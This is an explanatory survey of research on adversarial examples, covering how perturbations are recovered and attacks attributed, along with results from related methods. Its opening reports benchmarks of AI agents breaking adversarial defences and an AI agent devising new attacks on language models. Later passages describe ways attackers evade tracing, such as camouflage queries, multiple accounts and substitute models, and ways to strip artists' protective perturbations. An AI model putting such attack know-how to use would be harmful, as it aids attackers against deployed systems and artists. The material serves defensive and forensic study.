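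The March 2025 preprint reported results for several single agents. When Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented the work at the ICML conference that July, they added a newer model and a combination of agents:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | March |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% | March |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | July |
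| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% | July |

Much of the gap between the two columns seems to come from the software. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 research defences into a form it could attack. A low score therefore does not show that the remaining defences are robust.

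Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and these attacks may have been in the models' training data. This probably did not raise the March scores much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

These scores are for models from 2025 and are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appears to be no published score for a 2026 model. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, ICML 2026) reported that an AI research agent had discovered new algorithms for attacking language models, which significantly outperformed all existing ones in the paper's tests.

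## Recovering the perturbation from an attacked image, 2020 to 2026

A purifier only has to produce an image that the classifier labels correctly. Someone investigating an attack may also want to know exactly what the attacker added. That means solving x' = x + δ, where the attacked image x' is known but the original image x and the perturbation δ are not. The equation alone has many solutions.

Suppose an investigator has the attacked four-pixel picture (59, 231, 20, 2). The original could be (56, 231, 24, 2) with a perturbation of (3, 0, −4, 0), or (60, 231, 20, 2) with a perturbation of (−1, 0, 0, 0). If the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels, there are 5,103 possible originals, and a photograph would have far more. To choose among them, the investigator needs to know something about what ordinary pictures look like, what perturbations look like, or both.

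Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the perturbation δ, because detection requires only a yes or no answer. Restoring the label requires choosing one class from a list, while recovering δ requires estimating a number for every pixel value in the image. A correct label does not prove that these estimates are right, as the results of Liao and colleagues' denoiser showed.

### DARPA's programme

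In July 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). Researchers now use the same name for the general problem of working backwards from an attack. The official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), covers attacks on machine-learning systems as well as faked images, video, audio and text. In it, DARPA justifies the programme by the difficulty of identifying the tools and people behind an attack.

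According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), the first phase was to produce algorithms that identify an attack's "toolchain", the set of programs and processes used to make it. The second was to build searchable databases of toolchains. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists the longer-term goals, including automatically grouping attacks into families, learning a new signature from a few examples and working at internet scale.

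DARPA also hoped to learn something about attackers from their toolchains. A slightly modified public tool would suggest that the attacker was skilled enough to adapt it, and an unfamiliar type of attack might point to greater skill and resources. The second inference is weaker, because an attack might seem unfamiliar only because the database lacks the public tool that produced it. For these purposes, the recovered perturbation is mainly evidence for identifying the attack method and the attacker.

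### Training a denoiser to recover δ

The programme funded Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, who turned perturbation recovery into a defined task with its own tests. They train a denoising network D to estimate the original picture, then subtract that estimate from the attacked one:

x̂ = D(x')  and  δ̂ = x' − x̂.

Any error in the estimated original x̂ becomes an equal and opposite error in the estimated perturbation δ̂. For example, if x̂ is 3 levels too bright at some pixel, δ̂ is 3 levels too low there.

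The training data are pairs of attacked and original ImageNet pictures. Gong and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack against five networks and kept 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations of attack and network. They used 37,500 of these pairs for training and the rest for validation. For testing, they made another 28,000 attacked pictures with the same attacks and networks. The PGD budgets ranged from 1/255 to nearly 40/255, which made many of the perturbations much larger than the 4/255 usual for ImageNet.

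The simplest training objective is the reconstruction loss, the average absolute difference between x̂ and x. Gong and colleagues add a prediction-alignment loss with two terms:

CE( f(x̂), f(x) )  +  CE( f(x + δ̂), f(x') ).

Here f is a fixed classifier, VGG-19, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two sets of class probabilities agree. The first term trains the estimated original to get the same class probabilities from the classifier as the true one. The second term trains the estimated perturbation so that adding it to the true original causes the same mistake as the attacked picture. The full objective is the reconstruction loss plus 0.025 times the alignment loss.

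They also varied the training pictures by cropping and padding them, and by using CutMix to paste a rectangle from one picture into another. These operations move or remove parts of the picture and its perturbation together but leave the remaining pixel values intact, whereas blurring or recolouring would alter the fine differences that the denoiser has to learn. For the alignment loss, they used only altered versions that didn't change the classifier's answer to either the original or the attacked picture. The complete method is called class-discriminative denoising, or CDD-RED.

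### Three ways to score an estimate

Gong and colleagues measure success at three levels:

- **Pixels.** The reconstruction error is the average ℓ2 distance between x̂ and x.
- **Predictions.** Benign alignment is the share of pictures for which the victim model gives x̂ the same label as x. Adversarial alignment is the share for which it gives x + δ̂ the same label as x'.
- **Attribution.** Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of a picture that most support a given class, produces one map for the estimate and one for the true picture. The score is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either.

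They compared CDD-RED with a denoiser trained only on the reconstruction loss and with denoised smoothing, the method of Salman and colleagues, which also tries to preserve the classifier's answer to the original picture:

| Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign alignment | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
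| Adversarial alignment | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |

Plain denoising has the lowest pixel error but restores the fewest correct labels, because the reconstruction loss weights errors in all directions equally, while the classifier is more sensitive to some directions than others. In the four-pixel classifier, an estimate of the original that is 2 levels too dark at every pixel has an ℓ2 error of 4 and reduces dog's lead over ship by 9.5 points. An estimate with errors of −5, +4, +2 and 0 has a larger ℓ2 error of 6.7 but raises the lead by half a point. An attacker chooses the directions that most affect the classifier's output, so even a small remnant of the perturbation can keep the label wrong.

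A further experiment used the altered training pictures without the alignment loss, to separate the effects of the two. The reconstruction error was 8.92 and benign alignment only 47.61 per cent. Most of the improvement in labels therefore came from the alignment loss, which also made the reconstructed pixels somewhat less accurate.

Denoised smoothing restored slightly more labels than CDD-RED but had a much larger pixel error. Its training includes no check on the perturbation's effect, and in tests with weakened attacks it greatly overestimated the perturbation. CDD-RED's benign alignment was about one percentage point lower, but its adversarial alignment was eight points higher.

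CDD-RED also did better on attribution maps. In one example, where an attack made the classifier label a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a shower curtain, the maps from CDD-RED's estimates were closer to the true ones than those from either alternative. Over the whole test set, CDD-RED had high overlap scores more often than the alternatives did.

Investigators cannot compute adversarial alignment for a real attacked image, because x + δ̂ requires the true original x, which they do not have. Substituting the estimated original x̂ does not help, since δ̂ is defined as x' − x̂ and x̂ + δ̂ therefore always equals x', however bad the estimate is. Researchers can use the score to rank methods when the originals are known, but investigators cannot use it to check whether a particular recovered perturbation is right.

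### How close the estimates are

Gong and colleagues' measurements show that their method, CDD-RED, recovers perturbations only approximately. In one test on PGD attacks, the perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 20.60, and CDD-RED's estimates were off by 11.73 on average, more than half that length. *SHERLOC* (2026), a later paper on learning an attacker's characteristics, nevertheless credits Gong and colleagues with showing that the exact perturbation can be recovered.

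CDD-RED evidently captures a perturbation's effect on the classifier much better than its pixel values. The gap was larger for the same denoiser on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255. The reconstruction error was 1.52, while an estimate of no perturbation at all would have been off by at most 1.74, the maximum length of a perturbation within this budget. Yet the estimated perturbations, when added to the original images, reproduced the attack's wrong label 99.55 per cent of the time.

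The estimates also work as attacks. Gong and colleagues recovered perturbations from PGD attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on four other networks. The estimates fooled these networks 77.5 to 90.0 per cent of the time, more often than those from either baseline.

CDD-RED's performance varied on attacks absent from its training. On AutoAttack, it achieved 94.58 per cent benign alignment and 88.39 per cent adversarial alignment. On Feature Attack, which makes an image's internal features resemble those of another image, benign alignment was 93.25 per cent but adversarial alignment fell to 63.48 per cent. On Wasserstein attacks, which measure a change by how far brightness moves between pixels, the figures were 97.5 and 37.5 per cent, meaning that the denoiser restored nearly every label but usually failed to recover a perturbation with the same effect.

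An investigator would normally run a detector first, and detectors raise false alarms. Gong and colleagues therefore tested CDD-RED on equal numbers of attacked, randomly noisy and unaltered images. The classifier labelled 63.08 per cent of them correctly without denoising and 89.11 per cent with it, so CDD-RED still improved overall accuracy when the set included unattacked images.

### An attacker who knows the denoiser

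Those tests used attackers who did not know about the denoiser. When Gong and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, with a budget of 20/255, CDD-RED's benign alignment fell to 36.29 per cent and its adversarial alignment to 57.11 per cent. CDD-RED still did better than plain denoising, which scored 33.20 and 51.21 per cent, and denoised smoothing, which scored 27.27 and 55.41 per cent.

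The drop means that good results on past attacks do not carry over to an attacker who has the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini had found the same for Liao and colleagues' defence, which they broke completely with a much smaller budget, so 36.29 per cent may not be the lowest figure an attacker could reach. Gong and colleagues' attack sought only a wrong label, but an attacker who wanted to mislead an investigation could also try to control δ̂, for instance to make the perturbation look as if another tool had produced it.

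An investigator has one advantage over someone defending a live system, which is that the analysis can take place after the attack, with a denoiser the attacker has never seen. This helps less if perturbations designed to survive one denoiser also survive another, and perturbations often transfer between similar networks.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Gong and colleagues do not prove that their method's answer is right. A proof would have to rule out every other way of splitting x' into a picture and a perturbation, which is possible only if the two have known and different structures. Suppose every picture in a class consists of two equally bright pixels, so it is a multiple of (1, 1), and every perturbation is a multiple of (1, −1). Then the attacked picture (110, 90) can only be (100, 100) plus (10, −10). If perturbations could also brighten both pixels equally, this split would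 no longer be unique.

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, apply this idea to real pictures with two "dictionaries", which are large tables of examples. The columns of the first, D_s, are training pictures, arranged in one block per class. The columns of the second, D_a, are perturbations computed for training pictures, with a block for every combination of class and attack type. The attack types are ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The method looks for coefficients c_s and c_a that solve

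minimise  Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂  subject to  x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a,

where i runs over the classes and j over the attack types. The sum favours solutions that use few blocks. Coefficients of 3 and 4 cost 5 if they belong to the same block, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, but 7 if they belong to different blocks. The blocks in the solution indicate the picture's class and the type of attack. D_s c_s is the estimated original and D_a c_a the estimated perturbation.

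This approach depends on three assumptions:

- The attacker adds a perturbation of a single type, limited in one of the three norms.
- The original picture is a weighted sum of training pictures from its own class. This is nearly true of photographs of one face under different lighting, but not of all handwritten versions of a digit.
- The perturbation is a weighted sum of perturbations of the same type, computed for training pictures of the same class.

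Thaker and colleagues justify the third assumption for networks of rectified linear units. Within one linear piece of such a network, the gradients for all images lie in the same low-dimensional space. So if a training image of the right class lies on the same piece as the test image, the dictionary should contain what is needed to build the test image's perturbation.

The argument applies most directly to a one-step ℓ2 attack, whose perturbation is a multiple of the gradient. An ℓ∞ attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, which is a nonlinear operation. PGD also computes gradients at several points, and earlier measurements found that even a single FGSM step usually leads onto a different piece.

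Under these assumptions, the method identifies the right class and attack type exactly when x' can be built from the right blocks with a lower objective value than from any combination of the others. Thaker and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition based on angles: the columns of the right blocks must cover their own space without large gaps between directions, and the columns of all other blocks must point far enough away from that space. The theorems guarantee the class and attack type, and the split into x and δ is then unique if the spaces of possible pictures and possible perturbations share no direction.

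They tested the method on the Extended Yale B collection, photographs of 38 people in different lighting, because these images fit the second assumption well. Under attack, an ordinary network identified 24.3 per cent of the faces correctly on average, and the decomposition identified 96.3 per cent. The decomposition identified the attack type correctly in 55.7 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The perturbation was evidently harder to identify than the face, even on data chosen to suit the theory.

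### Replacing the dictionary of pictures with a generator

Most photographs are not weighted sums of other photographs. In *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023), the same researchers replaced the first dictionary with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. They kept the dictionary of perturbations and solved

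minimise  ‖x' − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ × Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂.

The algorithm alternates between adjusting z, which changes the estimated original, and c_a, which changes the estimated perturbation. Because G is not linear, the search could settle on a poor solution. Thaker and colleagues prove that without the second term it converges to the correct z and c_a, with the squared error shrinking by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If the error shrank by 10 per cent per step, about half a per cent of it would remain after 50 steps. With the second term included, they prove that the minimised quantity converges to its lowest value at a similar rate.

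The proof requires a suitable step size and a generator with smooth activation functions, which excludes rectified linear units. It also requires a "local error bound", meaning that at every point on the search path, the gradient's magnitude must be at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the correct solution. The proof therefore assumes that the search never reaches a different split that fits x' equally well, because the gradient there would be zero but the distance would not. Thaker and colleagues verified the bound for small artificial generators and conjecture that it holds for practical ones.

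The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over PGD attacks of the three types. The first two columns give the share of attacked images classified correctly, and the next two give the share whose attack type was identified correctly.

| Pictures | Class, 2022 method | Class, 2023 method | Attack type, 2022 method | Attack type, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
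| Fashion-MNIST | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

The generator helped most where the earlier assumption about images was least realistic. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 examples, so its figures are rough. Thaker and colleagues suspect that attack types remained hard to identify on CIFAR-10 because the theory behind the perturbation dictionary holds only for fully connected, locally linear networks, and the attacked classifier was a complex convolutional one.

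These results do not measure how far the recovered perturbation is from the true one, so they cannot be compared directly with Gong and colleagues' reconstruction errors. *SHERLOC* addresses the dictionary problem by learning the structure of an attacker's perturbations instead of assuming it. The method is not restricted to images.

### Restoring only the label

Some users need the right label more than δ. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a car whose camera sees an altered stop sign. If the software detects the attack and discards the picture, the car does not stop. Stopping at every altered sign is also dangerous, because the original might have been a speed limit. The car needs the original label, and estimating that label is called rectification.

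Morimoto and colleagues' method attacks the image a second time. It lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label, step by step, until the label changes, and takes the new label as the original one. This can work because many attacks look for the smallest perturbation and stop just past the boundary between two classes, so a small further change often restores the original class. Earlier detectors had treated a label that changes this easily as a sign of an attack. The method needs no training and no estimate of the attacker's perturbation budget. Morimoto and colleagues tested it on images and speech with up to seven attacks, and found it more stable across attacks than an earlier rectification method and than defences that transform the input.

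The method assumes that every input is an attack, so a detector must first identify the attacked images. Given an unaltered stop sign, the method would keep changing the image until the classifier gave a wrong answer. It also has difficulty when a black-box attack leaves the image far from the boundary, or when a targeted attack has forced it into a class that the classifier originally considered very unlikely. In those cases, the nearest boundary may lead to a third class. An attacker could exploit this, since the Carlini–Wagner attack already has a setting, κ, that pushes an image further into the wrong class.

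A second attack does not recover the first perturbation. Gong and colleagues ran PGD again on images attacked with PGD, this time towards the true class, which they supplied. The strongest version restored 99.8 per cent of labels but increased the images' average distance from the originals from 20.60 to 27.53. Its estimate of the perturbation reproduced the attack's wrong label only 4.8 per cent of the time. In the same test, CDD-RED restored fewer labels, 83.2 per cent, but its estimate reproduced the wrong label 97.4 per cent of the time.

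### Perturbations that protect artwork

Recovery has also become a way to defeat perturbations that people add to protect their images. Artists use the programs Glaze and Nightshade to alter pictures before publishing them online. The changes are barely visible, but they interfere with image generators trained on the pictures. Glaze makes an artist's style harder to copy, and Nightshade makes the generator learn false associations between words and images. These are poisoning perturbations, because they act during training, but removing them also requires separating the original image x from the perturbation δ. The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times.

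*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the programs' availability is a weakness, because anyone can run them on ordinary pictures to make as many pairs of protected and unprotected versions as they like, much as Gong and colleagues made pairs with known attacks. LightShed learns from such pairs to estimate the perturbation in a new picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), it then measures the entropy of its estimate, which is zero for a blank map and higher for a varied one. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate.

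In tests on Nightshade, LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of protected pictures and flagged no unprotected ones. These figures do not measure how accurately it recovered the perturbation. Foerster and colleagues presented the work as a warning to artists and a reason to develop better protection.

Martin and colleagues offer an explanation for this success. They found that Glaze and Nightshade produce structured perturbations that follow the content of the picture and concentrate in particular spatial frequencies, instead of spreading out like random noise. Applying both programs to the same picture made the perturbations easier to detect. A recovery system can learn these regularities only if its designers know which program to study and can obtain examples, and an investigator facing a new attack may lack both that knowledge and the examples.

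Removing a perturbation does not require recovering it. In a paper accepted for the IEEE's SaTML conference, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues report that general-purpose image models remove protective perturbations better than LightShed does, although the models were not built for that task.

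## Identifying the attack method and the attacker, 2020 to 2026

Different attacks leave different traces in an image. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, Square Attack adds blocks of uniform colour, and DeepFool makes as small a change as it can. A classifier trained on many examples of each can learn to identify which attack was used, which researchers call attribution. DARPA's RED programme funded some of this work.

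### The attack method and its settings

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, borrowed two techniques from image forensics that bring out faint alterations. One is a Laplacian filter, which adds up a pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. The result is zero in a patch of even brightness, but −16 if an attacker has raised the central pixel by 2. The other counts co-occurrences, or how often each pair of values appears in adjacent pixels. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and an attack tends to increase the differences between them.

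They attacked ImageNet pictures with FGSM and PGD and trained a network to sort pictures into 13 classes, one for unaltered pictures and 12 for combinations of attack, settings and victim network. When the network only had to tell unaltered, FGSM and PGD pictures apart, it scored 97.8 per cent with co-occurrence counts and 91.9 per cent with the unprocessed picture. On all 13 classes, the unprocessed picture gave the best score, 92.8 per cent, compared with 83.5 for the counts and 76.6 for the Laplacian filter. The counts record how rough a picture has become but not where, which may be why the classifier often confused the two victim networks when it used them. It attributed 75 per cent of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet-50.

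Goebel and colleagues also estimated settings that were missing from the training data by averaging the settings of the known classes, weighted by the network's scores. The number of PGD steps was 8, 12 or 16, and the estimates had a root-mean-square error of 3.4 to 4.2 steps. This was worse than always answering 12, which would give an error of 3.3 if the three values were equally common. Step size was easier to estimate, with an error of 0.47 to 0.68 grey levels, compared with 0.82 for always giving the middle value.

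In the same year, Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, used a network to identify the attack, the victim network and the settings separately (*Adversarial Attack Attribution*, 2021). They assumed that a detector had already found the attacked pictures. Every task in the table has three options, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The ranges cover different victim networks or versions of an attack.

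| What the network had to identify | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, all in ℓ2 | 70–78% | 66–78% |
| The same, with FGSM and DeepFool in ℓ∞ | 50–58% | 99–100% |
| Which of three networks the attacker used | 50–83% | 84–100% |
| DeepFool's overshoot past the boundary | 28–36% | 49–100% |
| FGSM's ℓ∞ budget | 67–70% | 32% |

The last figure for MNIST is odd because the background of a digit is almost entirely black and FGSM brightens many of those pixels by exactly ε, so a program that looked for the most common non-zero value should find the budget at once. The classifier probably failed because of how it learned, not because it lacked evidence. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the attacks differed in strength and the network may have learned to recognise the size of a perturbation instead of its pattern. Dotter and colleagues tried to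 rule this out by comparing perturbations of similar size, but that left too few examples of some attacks to draw a conclusion.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much attribution depends on having the perturbation itself. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with images from ten ImageNet classes, using FGSM, PGD in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and Square Attack, each with four budgets. These 16 combinations and a universal adversarial patch made up 17 attack classes. They kept only successful attacks and trained a second ResNet-50 on about 124,000 examples to identify the attack class.

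An investigator does not have δ, so they also tried two simple ways of estimating it. The first compresses the attacked picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and subtracts the result from the attacked picture:

δ̂ = x' − JPEG(x').

The second, compressed sensing, rebuilds the picture from a random sample of its pixels and subtracts the rebuilt version instead. Random guessing among 17 classes would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

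| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| JPEG estimate | 85.05% |
| Compressed-sensing estimate | 55.39% |
| Attacked picture | 54.84% |

A picture's content varies far more than a perturbation of a few grey levels, so a network that receives the whole attacked picture has to find a faint signal among much larger variations. Subtracting the JPEG version removes most of the content, but compression also discards some real detail, which stays in the estimate. With the smallest budget, 1/255, this leftover detail can easily be larger than the perturbation, and the classifier did make most of its mistakes on small budgets.

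When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more ℓ2 budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy fell only to 97.18 per cent with the true perturbations, but to 72.11 per cent with the JPEG estimates. Treating each budget as a separate class is also awkward because a real attacker could choose a value between two of them. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest predicting the budget as a number instead.

The 54.84 per cent for attacked pictures is not a firm limit, because it averages four training runs with a standard deviation of almost 16 points. That spread suggests that training sometimes went badly. Goebel and colleagues got 92.8 per cent from unprocessed pictures, though with fewer kinds of attack and a network already trained on ImageNet. All the attacks in the later study targeted the same network, so its results do not show whether the classifier would recognise PGD against a different one.

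### The victim model

The gradient that an attacker follows comes from a particular network, so a perturbation may also carry information about that network. Yao and colleagues tried to infer four attributes of the attacked network, or victim, from the perturbation: its architecture, the size of the filters in its convolutional layers, the activation function between layers, and the share of weights set to zero. They trained 135 victim models for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of five architectures and three options for each of the other attributes. They attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small four-layer network, the parser, to predict the attributes.

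For attacked pictures, they placed a denoiser in front of the parser. They started with the perturbation-recovery network of Gong and colleagues, then trained it together with the parser so that its estimates kept the information the parser needed. The table gives results for one architecture, ResNet9, so the parser had three attributes to identify. Each had three options, so guessing would score 33 per cent. Budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, except for Carlini–Wagner, which has no fixed budget.

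| Attack | From the attacked picture | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| NES | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square Attack | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

Carlini–Wagner perturbations carry as much information about the victim as those from FGSM, but they are so small that much of it is lost when they are estimated. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of larger images, estimates of Carlini–Wagner perturbations gave an accuracy of 35.29 per cent, barely better than guessing. Square Attack never uses the victim's gradient, so even the exact perturbation contains little information about the victim. PGD gave consistent results across the five architectures and three datasets, with accuracies of 80 to 88 per cent from estimated perturbations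 and 90 to 97 per cent from true ones.

These tests used new images but the same victim networks as the training. A parser could therefore do well by learning the quirks of 27 individual ResNet9 networks, without learning how an attribute such as the activation function affects the gradient. In a real investigation, the parser would have to handle a network that was not in its training data, even if the network's attributes were.

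The parser did worse on attacks missing from its training data, but less so when they resembled attacks it had been trained on. Training on one ℓ∞ gradient attack improved results on other ℓ∞ gradient attacks, and the same was true among ℓ2 attacks and among attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Training on four attacks improved results on all types except Square Attack. Yao and colleagues found a consistent pattern when the victim's architecture differed between training and testing.

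An investigator of a transfer attack wants to identify the network used to compute the perturbation, not the one it fooled. Yao and colleagues computed PGD attacks on each of the 27 ResNet9 networks and tested whether the parser identified the source. It seldom mistook networks with rectified linear units for those with smoother activation functions, but it often confused networks that differed only in their share of zero weights. Perturbations transferred easily between the networks it confused but poorly between those it told apart. Similar networks have similar gradients, which probably explains both results. An attacker who relies on transfer will prefer perturbations that work on many networks, and those are the hardest to trace.

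Yao and colleagues also used the result to build a defence. If the parser reveals the source of a transfer attack, the defender can switch to a network with different attributes. Against attacks that had reduced accuracy to zero, switching raised it to 50.1 per cent when only the activation function changed and to 66.3 per cent when all three attributes changed. An attacker who noticed the switch could compute new perturbations on a network more like the replacement.

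### The class the attacker wants

A successful targeted attack reveals its target, because the classifier outputs it. Knowing the target earlier could help a service protect, for example, the person an attacker is trying to impersonate to a face-recognition system. In *AdvMind*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to infer the target from the attacker's queries while the attack was still under way.

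Attacks such as NES send rounds of queries scattered around the attacker's current image. AdvMind averages the queries in each round to find that image. The change in the image from one round to the next gives the attacker's direction, which AdvMind compares with the direction that would raise each class's score.

Suppose the centre moves from (100, 100) to (102, 99) in a two-pixel picture, a shift of (2, −1). If the score for "cat" rises fastest along (4, −2) and the score for "ship" along (1, 2), the target is probably "cat", because the "cat" direction matches the shift exactly and the "ship" direction is at right angles to it. AdvMind multiplies the probabilities from successive rounds, so each round adds evidence.

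An attacker can hide the direction by mixing in irrelevant queries. Pang and colleagues counter this with an average that gives outliers little weight, and also alter the service's answers. Near the estimated centre, the service returns scores from a linear approximation whose gradients for different classes differ more in direction. An attacker who follows these gradients reveals the target sooner. The altered scores stay close to the true ones, but they make the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate.

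They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of skin lesions and faces, with 100 queries per round. Without the two refinements, and against an attacker who sent no fake queries, AdvMind identified the target within ten rounds about half the time on the CIFAR datasets and 90 per cent of the time on the others. With the refinements, it was right about 75 per cent of the time by the third round in most cases, even when half the queries were fake. When 60 per cent were fake, its success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 10 per cent, but the attack's success rate also fell to nearly zero because so few queries were left for estimating the gradient.

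Ten rounds are only 1,000 queries, far fewer than many targeted attacks need, so a patient attacker could use more camouflage than these tests allowed. Pang and colleagues also assume a single attacker using one account. Attackers could split the queries across several accounts so that no one sequence shows the direction. An attacker who works on a substitute network sends the service no queries from which it could infer a target.

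### The copy of a model behind an attack

A company that sells the same classifier to many customers can prepare for attacks by giving each customer a slightly different copy. If a customer computes an adversarial example on their own copy and uses it to attack other copies, the differences between copies may reveal which one it came from. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, give the example of a buyer who uses the model in their own self-driving car to design an altered road sign, then defaces a real sign to deceive cars of the same make.

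The idea is older than that paper. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence that builds a different mathematical key into each copy of a classifier. While studying which internal signals set off the defence's alarm, the researchers noticed that they could often tell which copy an attacker had used to make a picture. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. The researchers trained a support vector machine on 5,000 attacked pictures to do this and tested it on 10,000 more. Larger, coarser perturbations were easier to trace. Preparing many copies was difficult, so the method may not suit a product with thousands of buyers.

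*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) set out the commercial arrangement in more detail. Each buyer receives the classifier inside tamper-proof hardware and can submit images but sees only the predicted labels. The seller can train every copy separately, or use less computation by modifying a trained model with a secret key for each buyer.

Fang and colleagues attach a small network, the tracer, to the classifier in each copy and train the tracers to behave differently from one another. A perturbation computed on one copy has to act on both that copy's classifier and its tracer. To find the source, the investigator runs the attacked picture through the candidate copies and compares the tracers' logits. Fang and colleagues report success with a range of architectures and datasets.

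In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (2023), Cheng, Min and colleagues give each copy of the classifier its own random mask, which makes it ignore certain pixels. The copy's gradient is zero at those pixels, so a gradient-based attack tends to leave them unchanged, and this pattern can help identify which copy was attacked. They developed one method for investigators who have the original image and another for those who have only the attacked one.

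These schemes identify the copy used to compute an attack but not the attacker, because the buyer may have lent the device to someone else or it may have been stolen. They also require the seller to have marked the copies in advance, so they cannot trace attacks computed on a public model or on a substitute the attacker built.

*Adaptive Attractors* (2023) considers an attacker who queries several copies and pools what they learn, which could produce a perturbation that reflects no single copy. In a student project in Hong Kong, *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) studied how to trace attackers who pool copies in this way.

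### One attack, many possible attackers

All these methods assume that different attackers produce different attacks. *SHERLOC* examines when this assumption fails. It describes an attacker by three components, written (K, C, O):

- **Knowledge, K:** what the attacker believes the model to be.
- **Capability, C:** which changes to the input the attacker can make.
- **Objective, O:** which effects on the output the attacker values.

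The attacker uses K to pick the change within C that should score best on O. The investigator sees the change and tries to infer how the attacker chose it.

A case with two pixels and two scores shows the difficulty. The attacker changes the pixels by a and b and expects this to change the scores by s and t.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Capability | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | s = 3a, t = b | a² + b² ≤ 4 | maximise s² + t² |
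| Ben | s = a, t = b | a² + b² ≤ 4 | maximise 9s² + t² |
| Cat | s = a, t = b | a² + 9b² ≤ 4 | maximise s² + t² |

Ann and Ben both maximise 9a² + b² inside the same circle. A change to the first pixel counts nine times as much as an equal change to the second, so they change only the first and choose (2, 0). Cat values both pixels equally but can change the second by at most two thirds of a unit, so she also chooses (2, 0). The opposite change, (−2, 0), would work equally well for each of them. An investigator who sees only the attack cannot tell whether the attacker thinks the model is especially sensitive to the first pixel, cares mainly about the first score, or has little control over the second pixel.

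*SHERLOC* proves that this is no accident of the example. For a linear model, take any observed attack and fix any two of the three components. Some choice of the third then makes that attack optimal:

1. If K and C are fixed, choose an objective that rewards movement in the observed direction and almost ignores movement at right angles to it. Within a circular limit, the observed attack is then the best choice. If the limit is an ellipse, rescaling the axes first turns it into a circle.
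2. If C and O are fixed, choose a belief that the model responds strongly in the observed direction and hardly at all in others. The attacker again maximises movement in that direction.
3. If K and O are fixed, draw the curve through all the changes that the attacker would value exactly as much as the observed one. Let the attacker's capability end at that curve. No permitted change is then worth more than the observed attack.

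The theorem is called non-identifiability, and the first step of its proof assumes an invertible model, which must have as many scores as inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 scores and 3,072 inputs, so there may be no objective that explains a given perturbation. The ambiguity between Ann and Ben arises even if the model isn't invertible, because tripling the believed effect on a score always has the same result as multiplying its weight by nine.

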